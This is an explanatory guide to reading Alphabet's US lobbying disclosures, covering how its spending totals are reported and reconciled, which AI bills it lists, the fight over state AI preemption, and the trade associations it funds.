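# Alphabet's lobbying and trade association ties on AI policy

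## How to read Alphabet's US lobbying reports and add up its spending

Alphabet, the American company that owns Google, YouTube and the robotaxi business Waymo, is one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence. Like most companies of its size, it lobbies, which means it pays people to persuade legislators and officials to write laws and rules that suit it. Some of these people are its own employees, and others work for lobbying firms it hires. Alphabet also supports trade associations, which are groups that companies fund to argue for their shared interests. All of this is legal in the United States and the European Union, and both keep public records of it.

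The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires organisations and firms that lobby the US federal government to register and report every quarter. Two kinds of report cover Alphabet's lobbying. A company files an in-house report for its own lobbying, with one total for expenses. A hired lobbying firm files an outside firm report for each client, with the income it received from that client. News stories about Google's lobbying budget draw on these reports, and the main difficulty in adding them up is that the two kinds overlap.

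### What the law counts

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) is the working manual for these reports. It is issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the reports, and explains how their offices interpret the rules. It does not have the force of law, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

For these reports, a lobbyist is someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a call, letter, email or conversation about policy with a covered official. Covered officials are members of Congress and their staff, the president, the vice president, White House staff, cabinet members and some other senior appointees. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research,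 planning and drafting behind them.

One person has to meet all of these conditions, which leaves gaps in the rules. The guidance gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer talks to officials but spends only 15% of her client time on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% of his time on it but never talks to an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, even if the client pays it well above the legal threshold.

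That threshold is $3,500 a quarter in income from one client for a lobbying firm, and $16,000 a quarter in total lobbying costs for a company with its own lobbyists. These sums are trivial for Alphabet. The more important rule is that a registered company must count the lobbying time of everyone on its payroll, lobbyist or not. If the chief executive flies to Washington to talk to an official about a contract, the total includes the plane ticket and a share of the chief executive's salary and benefits.

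Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends, so new figures appear around the 20th of January, April, July and October. Each report lists total expenses, general issue areas, specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists active in each area. It doesn't state the company's position on a bill. It also doesn't divide spending by issue, so nobody can work out from these reports what Alphabet spends on AI lobbying. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers tax, visas, subsea cables and the opioid crisis along with AI, all under the same total. Presenting that whole total as "AI lobbying" is probably the easiest mistake to make with these numbers.

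The total is a good-faith estimate that filers are supposed to round to the nearest $10,000, but not all do. For example, The Madison Group (2026), one of Google's outside firms, reported $45,000 for the second quarter of 2026.

Line 14 of the form offers three ways to arrive at an expense total:

- Method A uses the Act's own definitions. These leave out lobbying of state governments and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact their representatives.
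- Method B is for charities and follows the definitions they use in their tax filings.
- Method C is open to companies and trade associations and follows the tax code's rules on lobbying costs. It takes in state and grassroots lobbying but covers fewer executive-branch officials.

Google is not a charity, so it can choose only method A or method C. A company that picks method C must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract what it spends on state and grassroots lobbying.

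The choice of method also affects how association dues are counted. Under Method A, a company must ask each association what portion of its dues goes to lobbying and include that portion in its own total for the quarter in which it pays. The guidance states this duty only for Method A. The method ticked on line 14 therefore matters when comparing Google's total with another company's. If Google ticks Method A, its total should include the lobbying portion of its dues but exclude state lobbying, whereas a Method C total also includes state lobbying. The form has no line for naming the associations under either method.

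### Who files for Alphabet

Google Client Services LLC, an Alphabet subsidiary, has employed Google's in-house federal lobbyists and filed their reports since early 2020, so that is the name to search for. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, the same seven lobbyists recur across issue areas from advertising to energy.

Outside firms file a separate report for each client, and they do not all write the client's name the same way, so a search for one spelling can miss reports that use another. The Madison Group lists its client as "Google Client Services". Off Hill Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2026), which shows $50,000 in income, gives the name as "Google Client Services LLC", and other filers write "L.L.C." with full stops.

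Google's in-house total should already include these firms' fees. The Secretary and the Clerk say a company with its own lobbyists must include every payment to an outside firm, even though the firm reports the same money as income. They add that the company's total should logically be larger than the fees its firms report.

A parent company and each of its subsidiaries decide separately whether they have to register, based on their own employees and costs. If Waymo employs a lobbyist, Waymo files its own report, which a search for "Google" will not find. A full count for Alphabet would therefore add up the in-house reports of every subsidiary that files them. It would include outside firms' income only for subsidiaries that file no in-house report because they lobby entirely through hired firms.

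### The 2020 change and the executives' time

Google used to file in its own name, and its totals included lobbying by senior executives. *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes how this changed. It relies partly on unnamed current and former Google employees.

In early 2020 Google moved its lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services. Google reasoned that it no longer had to register because none of its remaining employees spent 20% of their time on lobbying. The subsidiary did have to register, but it counts only the time of its own employees, who do not include Google's executives. As a result, the cost of visits to Capitol Hill by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, no longer appears in any report.

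Google declined to say how much money this removes. The Tech Transparency Project estimated that a week of lobbying by Pichai in 2022, when his pay was nearly $226 million, would have added at least $4.3 million. That is more than Google has reported for any full quarter since the spring of 2025. But the week is hypothetical, and the $226 million includes stock awards, which lobbying lawyers told the group do count. In a year without a large award, the same week would add far less, so the estimate illustrates how the rule works but is a poor guide to how much is missing each year.

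The article also links the subsidiary to the fall in Google's reported spending, from $21.2 million in 2018 to $7.5 million in 2020. The group's own numbers support a weaker claim. The total had already dropped to $11.8 million in 2019, before the subsidiary filed anything, so the subsidiary can't explain roughly two thirds of the decline. The 12 outside firms that Google dropped in 2019 don't explain much of it either, since they had received only $1.8 million in 2018. Better evidence is the 34% drop in Google's reported spending at the changeover, from $2.74 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020. The executives probably account for some of that drop. Google gives other reasons for the lower numbers, including a reorganisation of its government affairs staff and the pandemic, though the pandemic could have affected only the last weeks of that first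 quarter.

The arrangement's legality is disputed. William Luneburg, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh who co-edited the American Bar Association's lobbying manual, told the Tech Transparency Project, "This is just a shell game that the Act doesn't permit." He argues that Google and the subsidiary should file a consolidated report covering the employees of both, because Google directs the subsidiary and it lobbies only on Google's issues. He also objects that the subsidiary names itself as its client when the real client is Google. Google called the move "a technical change that aligns with how other companies report" and said it fully complies with the law.

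The official guidance partly supports each side. In an example that is nearly Google's case, a lobbyist works for a wholly owned subsidiary and also advances the parent's interests, and the subsidiary registers. Under the guidance, a single report by the parent "may be appropriate" where the parent closely controls the lobbyists, which falls short of the duty Luneburg sees. But the guidance also describes the Act's policy as the disclosure of "real parties in interest", and a report that omits the chief executive's lobbying is hard to reconcile with that policy.

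Lobbying lawyers knew of a handful of other companies with similar subsidiaries, generally set up to make the accounting easier. The Tech Transparency Project looked at several and found no significant fall in reported spending after they switched to this structure, so the effect may be unique to Google.

### The totals, year by year and quarter by quarter

A series of spending figures that spans 2020 doesn't measure the same thing throughout. The figures below come from the Tech Transparency Project for years up to 2024 and from Bloomberg for 2025.

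| Year | Google's reported total | Executives' lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $21.2 million | included |
| 2019 | $11.8 million | included |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | left out |
| 2024 | $12.3 million | left out |
| 2025 | $13.1 million | left out |

For 2021 to 2023, the Tech Transparency Project says only that spending crept back up. Its $12.3 million figure is for "last year", which means 2024 because the article is dated 13 August 2025. A rise to $13.1 million in 2025 is consistent with *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which lists Alphabet among the companies that raised their lobbying budgets that year.

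The quarterly reports allow a rough check on Bloomberg's number. Quiver Quantitative (2025), an investor service that republishes new filings, puts Alphabet's spending at $3.17 million for the second quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives $3.6 million for the third. For the fourth, Quiver Quantitative gives $3.35 million, which Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) rounds to $3.4 million. These add up to about $10.1 million, which leaves $3 million of Bloomberg's number for the first quarter, in line with the other three.

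In 2026 the in-house total was $2.86 million for January to March, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), and $3.57 million for April to June, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The report for July to September was due on 20 October. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), so Google spent less. Google's exact total is on line 13 of Google Client Services' third-quarter report.

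### A worked example: the missing $3 million

From the reports of July 2026, Axios gives Google's second-quarter spending as $3.57 million, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns on money in politics, gives $5.3 million for Alphabet. For the first quarter, the in-house report gives $2.86 million and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $4.1 million. The half-year total is therefore $6.4 million using the Axios and in-house figures, or $9.4 million using Issue One's. The Financial Times, as summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, reported around $6.5 million, so it seems to have used the in-house reports as well.

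Double counting is a likely explanation for the gap. Google's total should already include outside firms' fees, so anyone who adds the firms' reported income counts the same dollars twice. A rough estimate supports this explanation. Issue One found 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet in the second quarter. If about seven of them are Google's own, roughly a hundred work for outside firms or for other subsidiaries. The Madison Group put two lobbyists on Google's account and received $45,000. At that rate, a hundred lobbyists would cost more than $2 million a quarter, compared with a gap of $1.7 million. The gap also grew between the first quarter and the second, as the number of lobbyists rose from 88 to 111.

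But Issue One's figures for other companies tell against this explanation. These are the two counts for the second quarter:

| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet / Google | $3.57 million | $5.3 million |
| Meta | $5.99 million | nearly $6 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

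Issue One's totals for Alphabet and Microsoft are higher than Axios's, but its totals for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI match. Those three also hire outside firms, so their totals would be too high if Issue One routinely added those firms' income. The difference may come from subsidiaries that file in their own names, such as Waymo for Alphabet and LinkedIn for Microsoft. If Issue One included these subsidiaries and Axios did not, Issue One's higher totals are not a mistake.

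Subsidiaries could explain the whole gap only if Waymo and the rest of Alphabet spent almost as much on lobbying as Anthropic does, which would be surprising. A mixture of subsidiary spending and double counting seems more likely. The double counting could come from two spellings of the client's name. Quiver Quantitative shows a first-quarter filing of $210,000 for "Google Client Services", separate from the $2.86 million for "Google Client Services LLC". If the $210,000 is an outside firm's income, anyone who treats these as two organisations and adds them together will count that money twice. It is a guess that this happened at Issue One.

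Someone could explain the difference between Issue One's figure and Axios's by downloading every second-quarter report that lists an Alphabet company as registrant or client, under every spelling, and calculating two totals: the income outside firms received from Google Client Services, and the spending of all other Alphabet subsidiaries. If the outside firms' income comes to about $1.7 million, Issue One counted that money twice. If the other subsidiaries' spending comes to that amount instead, Issue One's figure is right for Alphabet and Axios's is right for Google. Until someone checks, $3.57 million is the safer number to quote, as Google's spending rather than Alphabet's.

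Similar differences appear in totals for other companies. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. Adding outside firms' fees to in-house totals would produce this kind of difference.

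Issue One's headline figure of $41.8 million covers 11 companies and their leading trade associations, so it may count dues twice when a company reports them and an association then spends them on lobbying. The line under the headline gives the period as April to June, but the text gives it as January to June, and the daily average fits only the half-year.

The lobbyist counts are a less reliable measure than the dollar figures. Fortune (2026) reported Issue One's first-quarter count of 88 Alphabet lobbyists as one for every six members of Congress. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is easy to misread because most of these lobbyists are not Alphabet employees and many have other clients. In the second quarter, 31 of the 324 lobbyists whom Issue One counted for six companies worked at firms that represented at least two of the six. The count also leaves out Pichai and other executives.

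The exact sum is uncertain, but on either count Alphabet spent much less than Meta in the second quarter of 2026 and more than Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI. Even on the lower count, Google spent about three times as much as OpenAI and nearly twice as much as Anthropic. Anthropic is catching up quickly, though, and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

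## How to find which AI issues Alphabet lobbies on in Washington

The quarterly reports that give Google's lobbying total also list the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on. Google's in-house report for the second quarter of 2026 sorts them into 19 issue areas, each with a three-letter code, but there is no code for AI. Seven of the areas mention AI by name, including health care, education and foreign relations, so anyone who reads only the science and technology page will miss most of the AI bills.

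### The AI bills by subject

The table gives the main bills, the code to look under for each, and whether Google listed the bill in its fourth-quarter 2025 report.

| Subject and code | Bill | What it would do | Listed in late 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and likeness (CPT) | NO FAKES Act | Give people a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness | Yes |
| | Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which protected works they trained on | Yes |
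| Chatbots and children (CSP) | GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to check ages | Yes |
| | CHAT Act | Require age checks and parental consent for companion chatbots | Yes |
| Whistleblowers (CSP) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect workers who report AI dangers or violations from retaliation | Yes |
| Chip exports (FOR) | GAIN AI Act | Give US buyers first call on advanced chips before makers sell them to China | Yes |
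| | Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where exported chips are | Yes |
| | Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the cloud | Yes |
| | AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China | No |
| | SAFE Chips Act | Stop the government from licensing more powerful chips for China for a fixed period | No |
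| Models and research (SCI) | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Make developers of large models publish facts about training data and limitations | Yes |
| | CREATE AI Act | Set up shared national computing resources for AI researchers | Yes |

The science page has two more bills, the Great American AI Act and the American Leadership in AI Act, both new since late 2025. The titles are too broad to show whether the bills would regulate AI models, fund research or override state laws, so anyone citing the bills as evidence should read them first.

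The largest group concerns jobs and training, and includes the AI Workforce Training Act, the Small Business AI Training Act and the AI Literacy and Inclusion Act. Most of it is listed under LBR, the code for labour, antitrust and workplace issues.

Data centres come under the energy code (ENG), where Google lists the Data Center Transparency Act and two bills whose titles refer to electricity rates. The word "AI" does not appear on that page, so a search for it would miss these bills.

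The annual defence bill (DEF) is also worth checking because Congress often attaches other measures to it. In November 2026 it was a vehicle for export control legislation, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of what lawmakers plan to investigate. Google lists the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 without naming any provision, so some of its lobbying on chips could be under that heading.

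The entries are a bit messy. Google gives the number H.R. 6719 to two different titles and lists one bill, on a public education campaign about AI, under three codes. It also writes "XX" in place of some bill numbers. This can mean a bill was still a draft, but Google still uses the placeholder for the 2024 copyright disclosure bill, even though that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What Google added in six months

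Google's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists 13 bills with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, and its report for the second quarter of 2026 lists 28. Eleven of the 15 additions are on the labour page and deal mostly with jobs, skills and AI education. The other four are the AI Overwatch Act, the two broad bills on the science page and the AI PLAN Act, which Google lists among bills on scams.

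Listing more than twice as many bills doesn't mean lobbying twice as much. POGO cites a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, of at least 99 AI bills introduced in this Congress, so part of the increase may come from having more bills to list. Each bill also takes up one line, whether lobbyists spent a month on it or raised it in a single email.

Google also seems to copy old entries from one report to the next. Its second-quarter report for 2026 still lists the defence bill for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. It also lists the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. New entries are therefore better evidence of current interest than old ones. Judging by its additions, Google's newer concerns in the first half of 2026 were AI training for workers, further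 limits on chip sales to China and the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

Older reports can also fill in details about the lobbyists. Stephanie Doherty appears under most of the AI-related codes in both quarters. The 2025 report lists her earlier government posts, including director of legislative affairs at the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counsel to Senator Mark Warner, but that field is blank in the 2026 report.

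The next report to compare is the one for July to September 2026. Comparisons by bill number will stop working once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, because every unpassed bill lapses then and any that is reintroduced gets a new number. From then on, it is safer to search by title.

### Estimates of spending on AI lobbying

There is no official figure for Google's spending on AI lobbying. Estimating it as seven nineteenths of the company's $3.57 million lobbying total for the second quarter would assume that Google spent the same amount on every issue area.

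Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts lobbyists whose reports mention AI instead of spending. It found about 3,400 for 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. This method shows how widely AI has spread through Washington lobbying, but it doesn't distinguish specialists from lobbyists who mentioned AI once. It would count all seven lobbyists named in Google's second-quarter report as AI lobbyists, though three of them also appear on the report's health page, which covers the opioid crisis.

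Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The reporters searched the firms' reports for a list of keywords and added up the income on every report that matched.

This count overstates AI lobbying in one way, because its keywords include "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", and a match counts the whole fee. If a firm earns $50,000 from Google for work on taxes, visas and AI, all $50,000 goes into the AI total. The count understates AI lobbying in another way, because it excludes in-house reports, and with them the pay of Google's own lobbyists, as well as fees for advice from firms that haven't registered to lobby for a client. Bloomberg Government gives the example of Forbes Tate Partners,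 which works on AI messaging for a defence company without being registered to lobby for it, so those fees stay private.

The ranking has a similar problem because it counts Google's full fees to a lobbying firm whenever AI is one of the issues involved. Google hires firms for many reasons, whereas almost everything a firm does for Anthropic is probably about AI. Google's figure combines Google Client Services LLC, Google LLC and Google Cloud, which reduces the risk of missing reports, but it does not include Waymo.

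People who repeat the number often leave out these caveats. Even Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) says that AI lobbying "hit a record $130 million" in 2025. More accurately, outside firms earned almost $130 million from contracts that included AI.

### Which side Google took

The lack of positions in these reports matters most when Congress has rival versions of a bill, because a company's entry would look the same whichever version it supported. Google lists the Kids Online Safety Act, for example, which in August 2026 was part of a package that the Senate Commerce Committee approved unanimously. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that senators want tech companies to have a legal duty to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, while the version that the House passed in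 June has no such duty. The Senate package would also make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots.

Public statements, including testimony at hearings, can fill some of these gaps by supplying positions that the quarterly reports lack. The most useful is Google's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, made in response to a White House request for public comments. Under the LDA, neither testimony at a hearing nor a reply to a published request for comments is a lobbying contact, so neither has to appear in the quarterly reports.

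On copyright, Google used the submission to ask for rules that let developers train on publicly available material, including protected works, without negotiating with every owner. It relied on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and on exceptions for text and data mining. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) opposes this position and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. But the RIAA and Google both support the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would restrict the use of AI to make digital replicas. YouTube endorsed it in April 2025.

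On export controls, Google called for a balanced approach and criticised the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which limited chip exports country by country, for burdening American cloud providers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Google's criticism of it doesn't show where the company stands on the chip bills in its 2026 report, and its commercial interests are mixed. Google buys chips from Nvidia, designs its own and rents out computing power. The GAIN AI Act might help it as a buyer, while the Remote Access Security Act could drive away foreign cloud customers.

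Testimony can help show Google's position on a bill, but its wording needs careful reading. At a Senate hearing on "jawboning", or officials informally pressing companies to remove content, a Google witness said the company supports some of Senator Ted Cruz's recommendations "in principle", according to Tech Policy Press. Google later listed a JAWBONE Act in its second-quarter 2026 lobbying report. The testimony makes outright opposition less likely, but Google could still object to the bill's text because it endorsed only some of the recommendations, and only in principle.

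### The fight over state AI laws

Federal preemption, where a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter, is probably the biggest AI issue Google has lobbied on. Google's reports are nearly useless for tracking that lobbying because neither contains the word "preemption" or "moratorium".

In the spring of 2025 Republicans put a provision into Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Minkin, in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*, an analysis for Issue One, writes that states would have had to give up their power to regulate or lose broadband funding. Congress removed the provision before passing the bill. Google's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 lists the budget bill, which had become law months earlier, but doesn't specify any part of it. The bill also contained tax changes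 worth a great deal to large companies, so the listing alone isn't evidence that Google lobbied for the AI provision.

In its AI Action Plan submission, Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. That request is narrower than the proposed ban on nearly all state AI regulation. The claim that Google also pushed for the ban comes from a June 2025 Financial Times report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. It said lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban.

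Campaign groups make stronger claims. Minkin writes that "Big Tech" heavily backed the moratorium and that Alphabet spent $7.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, but quotes no statement from Google, and the figure covers lobbying on every subject. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, wrote in 2026 that Google and others "are pushing for blanket AI preemption". This is plausible given the 2025 submission, but "blanket" is doubtful because the preemption Google publicly asked for concerned frontier models.

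For 2026, the two broad bills on the science page are the obvious places to look for preemption language. Even if one contains it, the listing would show only that Google lobbied on the bill. A researcher would need a letter, blog post or testimony from Google, or reporting with named sources, to establish Google's position.

### Antitrust relief for safety cooperation

In the autumn of 2026 AI companies began to discuss whether antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, stops them from cooperating on safety. Gold reported on 21 October that AI labs were talking about antitrust as new lobbying figures came out. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

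Chatbot subscribers sued Google in September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The lawsuit gives Google a reason to want legal protection, but there is no public evidence that it has lobbied for any.

Google's reports are unlikely to settle the matter. It listed "competition regulation and antitrust law" in both quarters, before the waiver became an issue, and it has faced antitrust cases for years. The same phrase in the third-quarter report would therefore prove nothing about safety cooperation, though a new entry mentioning a waiver or exemption would be real evidence.

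### Contacts that no report shows

In both reports, Google lists contacts only with the Senate, the House or both under every issue area. It names no federal agency and no part of the White House, even though many of the important decisions on AI came from the executive branch. According to Bloomberg Government, the Trump administration cancelled Biden-era safety rules, moved to override state AI laws and approved sales of advanced chips to China.

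The reports leave out Pichai and other senior executives, who may have talked to the administration even if no report shows it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) covered Trump's meeting with AI executives at the White House in late September 2026. If Pichai was there, Google Client Services would not have to report it.

Issue One states as fact that the White House intervened to spare Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026. The first part of this account is well documented. Roll Call (2026) reported in May that Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to Pichai and three other chief executives inviting them to a 23 June hearing on child safety, and that they had not yet agreed to attend.

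The evidence for the intervention is thinner. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing*, Politico had five sources for a deal in which Grassley accepted lower-level executives and the administration backed his bills on child exploitation and "sextortion". International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Slammed For Letting Google and Meta CEOs Skip Senate Child* (2026) adds that executives from YouTube and Instagram would appear instead, at a hearing tentatively set for 28 July. Both outlets attribute the intervention to earlier reports, so they don't independently confirm it. Five sources are respectable support for a news story, but Issue One should have kept the word "reportedly".

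Issue One also presents the episode as protection that the companies' access had "bought". In Politico's account, Grassley wanted support for his legislation in return, and the account doesn't show what Google did, if anything, to bring about the deal. The story is a fair example of the kind of help that a lobbying report would never reveal, as long as anyone citing it says that it is reported and that the hearing was about child safety rather than AI.

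Payments outside lobbying raise similar questions. In October 2025 five senators asked Pichai and YouTube's chief executive whether a $22 million settlement with Trump was a trade for favours, while the Justice Department was suing Google over antitrust. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Sanders, Wyden, Blumenthal, Merkley Question YouTube, Google on Potential Quid-Pro-Quo Settlement* (2025) sets out their suspicion but doesn't establish that a trade took place. The senators were then in the minority and could not compel an answer, but Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers in January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker already covers ties between the White House and the industry.

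## How to trace the trade associations and other groups that Alphabet supports

Google's quarterly lobbying reports do not name the trade associations it pays, so the best place to start is a list the company publishes.

### What Google's list covers

Google's list for 2025 has about 385 names. It covers politically engaged trade associations, independent organisations and other tax-exempt groups that receive the "most substantial" contributions from Google's US government affairs and public policy team.

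The list gives no amounts and no threshold for "most substantial". It also doesn't separate membership from sponsorship. Everything appears under the heading "Trade Associations and Membership Organizations", including Georgetown University, the Embassy of Switzerland and the Rotary Club of San Bruno. A listing is therefore enough to say that Google supports a group, but not that Google is a member. The group's own membership page may confirm that.

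The list covers only one team's contributions, so a group that isn't on it may still get money from Waymo or other parts of Alphabet. The list also has slightly more names than organisations. The Queens chamber of commerce seems to appear twice under different names, and the think tank Third Way has a separate entry for its foundation.

Google says it updates the list every year, but the 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so it would not show support that began in 2026. The list's length has changed little. According to a shareholder proposal in Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the document sent to investors before the annual meeting, the count for 2022 was 368 groups.

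### The entries that matter for AI

Most of the list has little to do with AI. These are the main entries that do:

| Kind of group | Names on the list |
|---|---|
| Technology associations | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet, Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) |
| General business groups | US Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable |
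| Newer AI groups | AI Infrastructure Coalition, Center for AI Progress, Abundance Institute |
| Data centres | Data Center Coalition |
| Technical bodies | Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI |
| Frequent critics of Google | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Access Now, Public Knowledge |

These groups differ too much to be counted together as "Google's AI lobby." Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and civil society groups. Public Knowledge has backed antitrust action against Google.

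The newer groups need more checking because they have short records. The Abundance Institute is a think tank in Utah whose staff argued in 2025 for stopping states from regulating AI. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, was co-chair of the AI Infrastructure Coalition when she spoke in favour of a data centre in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2025. The Center for AI Progress's incorporation papers and tax return name the people in charge, so they could help show whether it is connected to Chamber of Progress. The similarity of the two names is not evidence of a connection.

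A search for "AI" or "technology" would miss some entries that are also relevant to state AI laws. Google supports the National Conference of State Legislatures, the National Governors Association, the Conference of Western Attorneys General and several foundations linked to legislators' caucuses. Events held by these groups bring companies together with the officials who write and enforce state laws, though the groups are not lobbying for Google.

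### Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and CCIA

Chamber of Progress has the clearest personal tie to Google. Adam Kovacevich, who had spent years there as a policy executive, founded the group in 2021 as a centre-left technology association. Amazon and Apple have also supported it. In 2025 it opposed California's SB 53, a law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety plans. It has also campaigned to protect AI training on copyrighted works as fair use, a position Google shares.

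CCIA was founded in 1972, long before Google existed, and NetChoice in 2001. Amazon and Meta have been members of both, so Google is one of several very large companies with an interest in what the groups do. NetChoice backed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. CCIA told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training AI on protected works can be fair use.

NetChoice spends little on federal lobbying. Two analyses by Issue One found that it spent $60,000 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $110,000 a year earlier, and another $60,000 in the second. Its $120,000 total for the half-year was less than 2% of what Google itself reported. TechNet spent far more, with $370,000 in the first quarter, down from $570,000 a year earlier, and $440,000 in the second.

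NetChoice's LDA total understates its influence because the group works mainly through lawsuits, and the LDA doesn't count litigation costs as lobbying. NetChoice and CCIA sued Florida and Texas over their social media laws, in cases that reached the Supreme Court in 2024. Depending on the accounting method, an association's LDA total may also leave out its lobbying of state governments, which pass most AI laws.

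Issue One's analyses don't give separate totals for Chamber of Progress or CCIA. Each group reports its total on line 13 of its own quarterly report, the same line Google uses.

### Following one group from the list to a bill

NetChoice makes a good example because it took a clear side on a major AI proposal.

1. Find the name on Google's list and look it up in a database of nonprofit tax returns, such as ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. Note the employer identification number, which distinguishes groups with similar names.
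2. Open the latest Form 990, the annual return that most large tax-exempt groups file. Line 12 on the first page gives total revenue, Part VII names the leaders with their pay, and Part IX has separate lines for legal fees and for fees to outside lobbyists. For a group that sues as often as NetChoice does, the legal fees are probably the better guide to its priorities.
3. Search the Senate's LDA database for NetChoice, both as a registrant and as a client. The reports give its quarterly total and the bills it lobbied on.
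4. Look for NetChoice's position on a bill in press statements, letters and testimony. NetChoice's public support for the ten-year ban settles the question here. For bills in California, the legislature's committee analyses are a great help because they list the supporters and opponents by name.

The tax return will be out of date. A group whose accounts follow the calendar year can file as late as mid-November of the following year if it gets an extension. Many returns for 2025 have therefore only just reached the tax authorities, and the public copies take longer to appear.

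Google's list shows that it gave money to NetChoice, but not how much. Form 990 has a schedule for large contributions, but the public copy leaves out the contributors' names, so it doesn't show what Google paid. Dividing NetChoice's revenue by its number of members wouldn't give a useful estimate, because associations often charge large companies much more than small ones.

Under the LDA, a group that registers to lobby must name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. However, the group can leave out an organisation that its public website lists as a member or contributor, unless that organisation runs the lobbying wholly or in major part. A blank entry is therefore weak evidence that Google took no part in the planning.

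The records show that Google supports NetChoice and that NetChoice backed the ban, but not that Google paid NetChoice to do so, or even wanted it to. In its own submission to the White House, Google had asked for something narrower.

### Does funding mean control?

Google says on its *Transparency* page that it respects the independence of trade associations and other groups, and that sponsoring one doesn't mean endorsing its whole agenda. Chamber of Progress, one such group, says that its corporate partners do not sit on its board and have no vote or veto over its positions.

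Both have an obvious interest in saying so. A funder can also have influence without a veto. The head of an association knows who funds it and can usually guess what those funders want, especially after working for one of them.

Still, the groups on the list don't all simply do what Google wants in return for its money. Google supports both the ACLU, which opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Abundance Institute, whose staff defended it. A group's presence on the list alone would not have been enough to predict which side it would take.

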